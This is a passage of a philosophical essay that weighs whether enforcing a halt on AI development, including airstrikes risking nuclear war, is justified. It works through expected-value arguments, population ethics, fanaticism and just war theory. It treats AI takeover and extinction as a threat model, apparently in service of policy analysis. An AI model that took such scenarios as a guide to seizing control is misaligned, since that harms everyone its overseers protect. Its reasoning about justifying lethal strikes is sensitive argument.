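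On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people not yet born. Schubert and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, which he considers conservative. That is more than a million for each person now alive. If humanity were certain to recover from a war that killed five billion people, extinction would be about two million times as bad as the war. Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that a war killing everyone would be roughly a million times worse than one killing 99 percent.

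Ratios that large depend on recovery being certain. If the war has a 2 percent chance of ruining the future, the expected loss is 2 percent of 10¹⁶ lives, which is far more than the five billion deaths. Extinction is then only about 50 times as bad as the war. In general, if the war has probability x of ruining the future, extinction is roughly 1/x times as bad.

Both views have implications that are hard to accept. Parfit describes a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe in the distant future. The policy also changes who meets and has children with whom, so the victims would never have been born without it. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for nobody, and nothing is wrong with it on the person-affecting view. The total view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives.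 Parfit looked for a theory that avoided both results and said he had not found one.

A compromise between them can be very close to the total view. If each future life counts for a thousandth as much as a life today, future lives together still count as much as 10¹³ present ones. With x at 2 percent, extinction is then almost 50 times as bad as the war. At a weight of about a millionth, the ratio drops to 3.5.

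### The formula with x in place of d

On the total view, deaths among people now alive are a tiny part of what is at stake, so x takes the place of d in the formula. The halt is better when:

q × [x + (1 − x)s − p(1 − r)] < p × r

If p is 10 percent, r is 30 percent, s is 7 percent and x is 5 percent, the halt removes 3 percentage points of extinction risk. If war comes, the chance of losing the future is 5 percent plus 7 percent of the remaining 95, or 11.65 percent. This is 4.65 points more than the 7 percent risk if the halt holds. Dividing 3 by 4.65 gives a break-even risk of war of about 65 percent, compared with about 5 percent when the calculation counted only living people and assumed a war would kill 60 percent of them.

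In the table, p and r stay the same while x varies. In the last column, the war ends the halt, so the survivors' descendants face the full 10 percent risk from AI.

| x | Break-even risk at s = 7% | Break-even risk at s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None: the halt wins at any q | 97% |
| 2% | None | 63% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 30% | 11% | 10% |

With the middle estimate for x, 2 percent, and s at 7 percent, the halt is the better choice on the total view even if it makes nuclear war certain. The war might kill 3.2 billion people, but the chance of losing the future would fall from 10 percent to about 8.9 percent. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the total view.

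The last column is probably more realistic for a full exchange. If so, accepting a war that is certain to happen is never worthwhile, but a supporter of the total view could still accept a very large risk of one.

The total view makes the most difference to people who think AI extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts p at 1 percent and r at 10 percent, and counts only the living, could accept a 0.25 percent risk of a war that killed 40 percent of people. That is slightly less than the risk implied by the middle guesses for enforcement. On the total view, with x at 2 percent, the same person could accept a risk of about 5 percent. Whether future generations count therefore matters more to this decision than whether Robock or Reisner is right about soot.

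These figures are somewhat biased against the halt, because x includes futures in which people survive under a permanently bad government, while p excludes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI.

### Whether the future is worth that much

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should put less value on preventing extinction now, since something else will probably cause it later. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, k. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − k) ÷ k. A risk of 20 percent per century makes the future worth four centuries like this one, while a risk of 0.1 percent makes it worth 999.

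Suppose the risk of extinction is k in every century, and a century of human life has value v. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ k, which includes this century and everything expected after it. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises the chance of survival by f × k. The policy is therefore worth (f × k) × (v ÷ k), which equals f × v. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent.

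Reducing the risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. If a risk of 20 percent per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent for good, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. He thinks greater wisdom would have to lower the risk far more than any current trend suggests, and he points out that a colony on Mars would give little protection from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

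His argument brings the total view closer to the person-affecting one. If humanity can expect four more centuries, with ten billion people born in each, the future contains 40 billion lives. That is only five times the number of people alive now, so their deaths again weigh significantly in the comparison. If a war would kill 60 percent of people now alive and x is 5 percent, the break-even risk falls from 65 percent to about 23 percent, which is still more than four times the break-even risk when only living people count.

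Rendall replies in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that the danger from superintelligence would not recur every century. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if it doesn't, the danger may be over. He also objects to assuming a constant risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the 10,000-year estimate much too low. He thinks there may be a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

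*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives numbers for a similar reply. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it reaches that safety. Preventing extinction is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if both were certain. A hundredth of Bostrom's figure is 10¹⁴ expected lives, or more than 12,000 for each person now alive. Whether such small chances of vast value should decide anything is a separate question, debated under the name "fanaticism".

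The replies are convincing against the assumption that risk stays constant, but they raise a problem for supporters of a very long halt. In both, a likely source of lasting safety is a superintelligence that protects humanity from everything else, a possibility Thorstad mentions but sets aside. If other dangers add up to the Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year, and a safe superintelligence would end them, then a fifty-year halt exposes humanity to almost 5 percentage points of extinction risk, more than the 3 points it removes in the running example. Rendall cites an economist who thinks the Stern figure is at least ten times too high, which would reduce that exposure to about half a point or less. Still, someone who wants a halt for the sake of the distant future has a strong reason to want it to end once AI can be made safe.

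Losing a long future is also bad only if that future would have been good. People already keep billions of animals in factory farms, and future people might create computer minds that suffer. If the future would contain more misery than happiness, losing it would be good according to the total view. Most people are not that pessimistic, but the 183 Americans surveyed by Schubert and colleagues expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

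One reply to doubts about the future's value is that living people can notice that things are going badly and change them. Extinction would end that chance, and it might not end the suffering, since the AI that replaced humanity could create minds that suffer. These doubts also make the loss of the future less terrible, whether a war ruins it or AI ends it. If the future is worth nothing on balance, the decision depends on deaths among the living, as it did in the original formula.

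AI might have a good future after humanity was gone. If machines can be conscious, their happiness counts as much as anyone else's on the total view. Suppose an AI that killed everyone would go on to create half as much value as humanity would have. AI extinction would then destroy half of the future's value, while a war that ruined the future would still destroy all of it. The break-even risk in the running example would fall from 65 percent to about 31 percent, or to 6 percent if the AI would create 90 percent as much value.

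There is little reason to expect an AI that nobody could control to create a wonderful machine civilization. If its goals were as accidental as Yudkowsky expects, they would probably not include making anything happy, and the AI might not be conscious. Even such a civilization would not benefit the eight billion people the AI had killed, who are the only ones that count on the person-affecting view.

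### Whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough

The total view can justify almost any sacrifice that reduces the risk of extinction. The New York Review of Books' reviewer starts from Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of ruin this century, and assumes the risk stays the same in every later century. The expected future is then worth about six centuries. Permanently halving the risk would double that. Giving up every dangerous technology would leave only the risk from natural disasters, about one in 10,000 per century, and would make the future worth 10,000 centuries.

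Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call this overshooting. They argue that no democratic government could stay in power while imposing such burdens, and that none needs to impose them. Cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge safety rules, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes even if it gives no weight to future generations.

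Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of up to nine billion, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

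This is a good argument for spending money on AI safety, but not for accepting a risk of war. When p is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, the halt also removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. Because extinction would kill everyone, that saves 330,000 American lives in expectation, worth $2.3 trillion at the same price and before discounting. If enforcement has a 0.27 percent chance of causing a full exchange that kills 90 percent of Americans, the expected loss is about 800,000 lives, or $5.6 trillion, so the halt fails the test. With p at 10 percent and r at 30 percent, the benefit is $69 trillion and the halt passes easily. Pricing lives changes neither result, because there are lives on both sides, so the answer still depends on p, r, q and d.

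The method also becomes less reliable when the risks are large. Economists estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, which typically add a risk of death of around 1 in 10,000. In the example, enforcement exposes each American to a risk about 24 times as large. Someone who wants $700 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may well refuse a 1 in 10 risk at any price. The method also relies on the choices of workers who can turn down a dangerous job, an option nobody has in a nuclear war.

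American cost-benefit analysis usually counts only Americans. McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence, argued that the interests of people in enemy and neutral countries count as well. Shulman and Thornley mention benefits to foreigners as an extra reason to fund their package. Foreigners would have little reason to object to better vaccines, but good reason to object to an airstrike that might start a nuclear war.

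Voters might also object. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5 and 15 percent. Another group of Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not make people give it a higher priority. If democratic consent limits what governments may do, as Shulman and Thornley believe, a government can't rely on the total view's 65 percent.

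Shulman and Thornley also argue that going beyond cost-benefit analysis would achieve little, because the cheapest measures remove most of the risk and leave less for later ones to remove. Much the same may be true of the halt. In the earlier illustration, the threat of airstrikes removed only one of the three percentage points but accounted for most of the added risk of war.

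## The objection from fanaticism

On the total view, so many future lives are at stake that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh billions of deaths. Critics call this reasoning fanatical. Some object to letting a tiny probability decide what a government does. Others object to calling the stakes infinite, because an infinite loss seems to excuse any means of preventing it.

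Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain modest gain. This goes well beyond ordinary reasoning with expected values. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with a charity that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and giving to it is not fanatical. Kosonen's *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it but has a tiny chance, say one in a billion, of giving them an extremely long and happy life. If that life is long enough, drinking the potion has a higher expected value than refusing it, but hardly anyone would drink it.

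Infinite stakes lead to the same result more quickly, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which develops a way to rank infinite outcomes, acknowledges this problem and notes that very large finite values cause similar trouble, so better mathematics of infinity may not solve it.

Still, treating the future as infinitely valuable would not justify every enforcement strike, any more than Schell's rule against gambling with humanity's survival would, because a nuclear war might ruin the future too. But it would justify any number of deaths that left the future intact. If the survivors were certain to recover, it would justify a war that killed seven billion people to lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. That is a good reason not to call the value of the future infinite.

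### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example of fanatical reasoning is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky invented and Bostrom later rewrote as a dialogue. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God's existence, thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can keep raising his offer, eventually to a vast number of extra happy days of life, until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Any stranger willing to make large enough promises could rob a person who always follows expected value.

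The journalist Dylan Matthews raised this objection to arguments for work on AI risk after people at an effective altruism conference told him that such work was enormously important however small its chance of success. He doubted that anyone could tell whether that chance was 1 in 10¹⁵ or 1 in 10⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers that he had given no reason to think the chance was below even one in a hundred. It also points out that Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, and says that his institute had disowned arguments that rest on tiny probabilities years earlier. In the comments, a reader who had attended the same conference confirmed that people there did use them.

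The objection from fanaticism applies to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Yudkowsky's argument does not rely on them, because he thinks AI is nearly certain to cause human extinction unless its development is halted. His estimate may be far too high, but that is a different objection.

The response also quotes Rob Wiblin, who puts the chance that a campaign volunteer swings an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Wiblin has never heard anyone tell volunteers to stay home because the chance is small. He is right that a small probability alone is no reason to ignore a benefit. But volunteering takes a few evenings and doesn't expose other people to a risk of nuclear war.

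### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

Fanaticism is difficult to reject without accepting something else that looks wrong, although most people reject it as soon as they see an example. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Then he offers 100 years at a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the probability, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

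One response is to take every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and most other philosophers call fanaticism. Another is to refuse one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, because no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The remaining response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That gives up transitivity, the rule that, for example, anyone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water must also rank tea above water.

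Timidity seems less sensible when the probabilities are less extreme. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Engineers can modify it so that in 99 of every 100 cases where it would have worked, it saves 10,000 people, and in the remaining case it saves 999. This is plainly an improvement. A second modification raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that the final machine is no better than the original, and therefore that at least one of the modifications was not an improvement.

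*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) uses a similar sequence to argue for fanaticism. The first option saves one stranger's life for certain. The next saves ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999 percent, and each later option offers vastly more lives at a slightly lower probability. If every step is an improvement, the last option, which almost certainly saves nobody, is better than saving the stranger. Philosophers call this a continuum argument. Wilkinson admits that a person could deny that every step is an improvement, and might find that easier to believe than fanaticism. He puts more weight on an argument about ancient Egypt.

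### The argument from ancient Egypt

Whether a city should build a hospital today does not seem to depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to let such facts matter. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, adapts the simplest version of the argument from Beckstead and Thomas. The table illustrates this version with numbers of lives saved.

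| | 99.9% of cases | 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1 |
| Ancient Egypt | 1 | 0 |
| A and Egypt together | 1,000,001 | 0 |
| B and Egypt together | 1 | 1 |

Option A is obviously better than option B. Suppose that a doctor in ancient Egypt saved one life in exactly those cases in which A would succeed, though nobody today knows whether she did. Adding that life to both totals should not change which option is better. With it included, the choice is between a 99.9 percent chance of saving 1,000,001 lives and saving one life for certain. This is like the devil's first trade, and the same reasoning works for all the others. Anyone who accepts transitivity and agrees that the Egyptian life is irrelevant must therefore take every trade.

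Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the principle behind this argument leads to a contradiction. He describes a lottery in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip creates two happy lives, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. Two other lotteries have the same odds but always create one fewer life, so the original is better than either. If distant events are irrelevant, having the original both here and in a distant galaxy must also be better than having one of the worse lotteries in each place.

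But Russell links the worse lotteries with an extra coin. If it lands heads, the lottery here creates one life, and the distant one creates one less than twice the original's result. If it lands tails, the results swap. Each lottery still has the right odds, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of the original. The principle therefore implies that one set of lives is better than an equal number of equally happy lives. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he grants that weaker versions of the principle can still support fanaticism.

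Wilkinson accepts the contradiction and proposes a weaker principle, under which distant events must be irrelevant only if they are statistically independent of the options, meaning that learning about one would reveal nothing about the other. The weaker principle does not apply to Russell's lotteries, because they depend on the same coins. It does not apply to the table either, because the Egyptian doctor succeeds in the same cases as option A. Wilkinson therefore needs a new argument.

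He compares a safe option with a long shot that has a higher expected value, and adds to both the same independent uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some. Philosophers call this stochastic dominance, and almost all of them agree that it makes the long shot the better option. If how life went in ancient Egypt is irrelevant to the choice, the long shot must also be better without the added uncertainty.

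The new argument avoids Russell's contradiction, but as Wilkinson points out, it supports nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory, not just fanaticism, and rules out caution about risk. He also assumes that adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome never changes which option is better. People who care most about avoiding disaster would deny this, since a given loss matters more to them when less would remain after it.

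Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, gives an example in which distant lives seem relevant. Humanity must flee the Earth and can build only one of two starships. One works only if a certain physical theory is true, and that theory also implies that the universe is full of other civilizations. The other works only if a rival theory is true and humanity is alone. The two theories are equally likely. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the ship that works if humanity is alone, because intelligent life would then almost certainly survive somewhere, whichever theory is true. Wilkinson's weaker principle allows that choice, since the ships and the civilizations depend on the same theories. But if distant lives can matter in this case, it is less obvious that they never matter in others.

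### Ceilings and small probabilities

A common way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much any outcome can count, which economists call bounded utility. Each additional happy life then adds less than the one before. Near the cap, no further increase can make up for a lower probability, so the dying person would eventually stop trading with the devil.

Under a ceiling on value, however, the value of helping people depends on how much good exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would not become trivial if civilizations had once flourished in distant galaxies. A ceiling can also make extinction count for more relative to everything else. Suppose a scale runs from 0 for extinction to a ceiling of 100, and a long, happy future scores 99.999999. Five billion deaths, followed by a full recovery, might change only the eighth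 decimal place. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth about 0.0001 points, which is thousands of times as much. A government that used this scale would accept a great many deaths for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, which is what a ceiling is meant to prevent.

The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers to treat very small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton argues that people live only once. A gambler who places thousands of bets can expect wins and losses to average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion bet. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on countless decisions by different people, so long shots can succeed across all of them. That reply is fair for charity but much weaker for extinction, because humanity has only one future and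 cannot average its losses over many.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems, because any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. A person may have a 50 percent chance of ten more happy years, but each exact way those years could go is extremely unlikely, so someone who ignored every unlikely outcome could end up ignoring all ten years. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, except to break ties.

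Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the repaired rule gives no protection when the main risk is already substantial. If extinction has a 10 percent chance, it is not among the rare extremes, so the rule gives full weight to a cut from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent. Most real decisions about extinction concern a small change in a sizable risk, whereas philosophers' examples usually concern a tiny chance of a prize that is otherwise impossible to get.

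Under a stricter rule, a large enough certain benefit would always be better than a small enough change in probability, whatever is at stake. Tarsney proves that people who follow such a rule will have circular preferences. Suppose the rule is that saving 1,000 lives for certain is always better than changing the probability of any outcome by one in a million. Divide the possible futures into a million equally likely cases. Save 1,000 extra lives in every case but lose a billion lives in the first. This is an improvement according to the rule, because the loss has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Then save another 1,000 lives in every case and lose a billion in the second, and so on. After a million steps, every case has gained a billion lives and lost a billion, so everything is as it was at the start, even though each step was an improvement according to the rule.

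Tarsney grants that a circle this long would be hard for anyone to exploit, but he still finds it unacceptable. He also raises the serious objection that a fanatic would prefer a ticket in a suitably designed version of Russell's coin-flipping lottery to any prize the lottery can award. Whatever she wins, she will trade it for a new ticket, even one with slightly worse prizes than her first. In his 2026 book, Tarsney concludes that both extremes are irrational and that a wide range of attitudes between them is rationally permissible.

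Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, would rather not apply formal theories to such cases. He regards them as models, which can work well for ordinary choices and fail when the values are enormous. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that a person's choices in the devil's trades will be reckless, timid or intransitive with or without a formal theory. Schwitzgebel answered that nobody has to commit in advance to what they would do. But a government that has found an illegal data center can't put off the choice for long, because the project continues while it waits.

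### When an enforcement strike is fanatical

The case for a halt is not fanatical if the risk of extinction from AI (p) is 10 percent. A halt that removes 30 percent of that risk (r) lowers it by 3 percentage points, or about one chance in 33. In expectation, that saves 240 million people now alive, not counting future generations. Even if p is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, the reduction is one chance in 1,000, at least 100 times the chance that Wiblin gives a campaign volunteer.

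People tend to dismiss chances this small. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one. But someone who rounds a 1-in-1,000 benefit down to zero should treat the risks of enforcement the same way. On the middle estimates, enforcement has about a 1-in-370 chance of causing a full nuclear exchange and about a 1-in-18,500 chance of causing one that ruins humanity's future.

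A single strike, however, can be clearly wrong on the person-affecting view. Suppose satellites find a building that has one chance in 1,000 of housing an illegal AI project, and such a project would have one chance in 1,000 of causing extinction. Destroying the building would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, saving an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. If the strike also raised the risk of a war that would kill five billion people by one percentage point, it would cause 50 million expected deaths.

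On the total view, whether the strike is justified seems to depend on how many lives the future holds. A 1 percent risk of killing five billion people is an expected loss of 50 million lives. A one-in-a-million chance of saving the future outweighs that loss only if the future holds more than 50 trillion lives. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ is 200 times that, so the total view would easily favor the strike. This result is fanatical because a government would be taking that risk for a strike that almost certainly prevents nothing.

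But the calculation assumes that the war cannot damage the future. If x is 5 percent, a 1 percent risk of war brings a 0.05 percent risk of ruining the future, or 500 in a million. The strike removes one chance in a million of losing the future and adds 500. It therefore fails whether the future holds 50 trillion lives or 10¹⁶, because the war puts the same future at greater risk. The strike would pass only if x were below about one in 10,000, and even the low estimate for a full exchange, 0.1 percent, is ten times that.

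The strike's added risk outweighs its benefit even if we expect AI to kill everyone anyway. If p is 95 percent and survivors of the war would face the same danger, only one in 20 of the futures ruined by the war would otherwise have lasted. The added risk then falls from 500 in a million to 25 in a million, which is still 25 times the benefit.

Supporters could reply that a strike does more than destroy one building, because ignoring a violation would encourage others. If ignoring it made the whole halt 1 percentage point more likely to collapse, and the halt removes 3 percentage points of extinction risk, the strike would lower that risk by 300 in a million. This is still too little if x is 5 percent. If x is 2 percent, the war adds only 200 in a million, and the strike passes on the total view, though it fails by a factor of about 20 if only the living count. The reply is reasonable, but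 it depends on evidence about how other governments would react, and a larger estimate of the future's population cannot replace that evidence.

An argument in Tarsney's book might seem to require even people who reject fanaticism to take some long shots. Nobody knows how much happiness and suffering the past contained, or how much exists elsewhere in the universe. When that uncertainty is wide compared with the stakes, the option with the higher expected value also has the better chance of reaching any given total, so stochastic dominance favors it. Under plausible assumptions, this happens when the long shot's chance of success is greater than the loss it involves divided by the width of the uncertainty. For a one-in-a-million chance that kills 50 million people for certain, the uncertainty would have to be about 50 trillion lives wide. Tarsney estimates that the uncertainty about past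 lives on Earth is at least billions of human lives, and more if animals count. Whatever the right figure is, his argument favors only options with the higher expected value, and the one-in-a-million strike has a lower expected value than the alternative unless x is extremely small.

A consistent fanatic should therefore oppose that strike, which looks justified only to someone who counts every future life but treats x as zero. Someone who gives full weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the future cannot ignore a 500-in-a-million chance of losing it, and calling the future infinitely valuable does not change the ratio between those chances. Uncertainty about x does little to justify the strike. A person who is 90 percent confident that a nuclear war would leave the future unharmed, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that x is 2 percent, should use the average of 0.2 percent,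 which is still 20 times too high for the strike to be justified.

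## Whether states may impose this risk on everyone

A farmer in northern Nigeria has no part in the dispute over AI. Her country has no nuclear weapons, and nobody has asked her whether the great powers should bomb a data center. If the bombing led to a full nuclear exchange, she might starve. The calculations so far have counted her only as one of eight billion people in a total of expected deaths. But most people would say she can object to being put in danger even if doing so lowers that total, just as a patient can object to a surgeon who wants to take her organs to save five others.

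### Killing and letting die

Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A driver taking five people to a hospital for antivenom will arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Running that person over seems wrong, even though the five will otherwise die. Warren Quinn argues that this is because people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped. The right not to be harmed isn't absolute, but it takes far more to override.

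An alliance that bombs an illegal data center starts a chain of events that may kill the farmer, while one that leaves it alone allows whatever the AI does next. So perhaps deaths from enforcement should count for more than deaths from AI. On the middle estimates, enforcement causes about 8.6 million expected deaths through full nuclear exchanges. If p is 10 percent and r is 30 percent, the halt prevents 240 million, so deaths from enforcement would have to count about 28 times as much as deaths from AI to outweigh them. That weight isn't absurd, since someone who refuses to kill one person to save five might also refuse to kill one to save 28. If p is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, the halt prevents only 8 million deaths, which is fewer than enforcement causes even without the extra weight.

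The comparison with the driver is a little unfair to the allies, because they would not be aiming at the farmer or using her for anything. Her death would be a side effect, as in Philippa Foot's case of a runaway trolley whose driver can steer it away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think he may do so. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander with a switch. She at first thought the bystander could turn the trolley too, but in 2008 she argued that few bystanders would turn it onto themselves, so they have no right to turn it onto a stranger. That objection has less force against the allies, because their own cities would be the first targets of retaliation.

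Another government would also have to decide to launch the missiles. Suppose a kidnapper threatens to shoot his hostages if the police arrest his partner. If they make the arrest and he shoots, he is the murderer, but the police still have to explain why they went ahead. The police have to take the hostages into account, but the threat can't automatically make the arrest wrong, because then anyone willing to make a terrible threat could do as he liked. The allies are in much the same position. They can fairly put most of the blame for a nuclear war on whoever started it, but they still have to consider the people it would kill when they decide what to do.

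### People who never agreed

In October 1947 Bertrand Russell told an audience in Amsterdam that Western Europeans risked becoming "helpless victims of a conflict of giants," according to a news report headlined *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*. A famine caused by nuclear war would put people in most of the world in the same position.

Supporters of a halt answer that AI developers are already endangering the same people without asking them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says that a product that endangers only informed customers should by default be left to them and the company. If it might kill people nearby, like cigarette smoke, cities and countries can make their own rules. If it might kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties, and he puts superintelligence in that group. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that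 leaving AI alone respects people's consent.

One unauthorized risk doesn't justify another. Villagers may have a right to shut down a factory that is poisoning their water, but that doesn't entitle them to flood the next village in the process. However, people couldn't live under a ban on all unauthorized risk, because every driver endangers strangers. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise the related problem that almost anything a person does may lead to harm in the distant future, so a strict rule against causing harm would seem to require doing as little as possible.

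A more workable test is whether the policy makes each person safer. The table assumes that p is 10 percent and r is 30 percent. It shows the chance of dying in a war or from AI for three people: the farmer, who is assumed to die in any full exchange; an average person, who has a 40 percent chance of dying in one; and someone certain to survive one. The last column shows these chances just before a strike on a great power, when the risk of a full exchange is about 8 percent. It assumes that refusing to strike would end the halt and that striking would save it.

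| Person | No halt | Halt adopted, 0.27% risk of war | Strike ordered, 8% risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would certainly die in the war | 10% | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| Average | 10% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Would certainly survive it | 10% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

When governments adopt the halt, it makes everyone safer, including the farmer. It is more like a vaccine with a rare side effect than like the surgeon's plan, because the people who bear the risk are also the people it protects. By the time of the strike, this is no longer true. Expected deaths are about the same with or without the strike, but the strike makes the farmer much less safe and makes the people most likely to survive a war safer. This unequal effect is a serious objection to the strike, and the total of expected deaths doesn't reflect it.

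Even the adopted halt might not help the farmer if p is low. If p is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, adopting it raises her risk of death from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. She may also disagree with the allies about p, and that she would accept the halt if she shared their beliefs doesn't mean she has consented to it. Similarly, a doctor is not allowed to vaccinate a competent adult who refuses because he thinks the disease is a myth. Governments do impose risks on citizens who disagree, but those citizens can usually vote, and the farmer can't vote in American or Chinese elections. The nearest practical substitute for her consent is her own government joining the halt, which is a reason to want a very broad coalition before anyone threatens force.

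### The tests of just war

Just war theory tries to justify some wars while limiting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional tests for going to war, including a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality and last resort. *War* treats only the last two as strictly necessary and the others mostly as help in judging them. A single airstrike may not be a war, but anyone who orders one on a nuclear power should be ready to justify the war it could start.

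Traditional just war theory accepts national defense, including the defense of allies, and intervention to stop atrocities as just causes for war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeals to national defense. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense, and says that defense against superintelligence may have to come before the danger arrives. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a government that builds a data center has not attacked anyone and may sincerely expect its AI to cure diseases.

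Force can still be justified against someone who means no harm. If a man is about to strike a match in a building full of gas, the people inside may knock it out of his hand even if he can't smell the gas. They are not justified if there is no gas, however sincerely they believe there is, though their mistake may be forgivable. So whether the allies have a just cause depends largely on whether the project is as dangerous as they think. That is hard to establish because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong.

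Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, justifies some deterrent force by a principle that also explains self-defense. If an aggressor knowingly and wrongfully forces a victim to choose which of them will be harmed, the victim may choose to harm the aggressor. A government that knew it was endangering everyone would plainly lose its right to object to a strike, but one that disbelieved the allies' warnings would be harder to blame. The principle doesn't justify harming the farmer, who has forced nobody to make such a choice.

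Force can be a last resort even when diplomacy or sanctions might still work, because they almost always have some chance of working. If a gentler method is also less likely to work, the allies must decide whether the harm it avoids is worth the lower chance. In the earlier illustration, sanctions alone removed two percentage points of extinction risk, and the threat of strikes removed one more. That extra point saves 80 million lives in expectation, easily enough to justify the threat on the middle estimates. But an airstrike is not the last resort if sabotage would work. The draft agreement does not explicitly require members to try cyberattacks before airstrikes, though it requires any action to be necessary and proportionate.

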